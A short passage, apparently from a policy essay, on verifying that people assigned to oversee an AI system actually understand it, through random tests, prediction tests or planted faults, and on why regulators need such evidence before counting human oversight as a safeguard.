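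Testing only when the checklist gives an unclear result is also risky, because a checklist based on records can give a clear but wrong result. Some tests should therefore be given at random, whatever the checklist shows. A smaller company could use a short prediction test or a single planted fault instead of a full audit. These would reveal less about why people made their decisions, but somebody would still have to show knowledge of the system.

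Sterz and colleagues report that critics of human oversight want evidence that people can oversee an AI system before the law requires them to. If testing people is too expensive even on a small scale, regulators can't get that evidence, and they have less reason to count human oversight as a safeguard.
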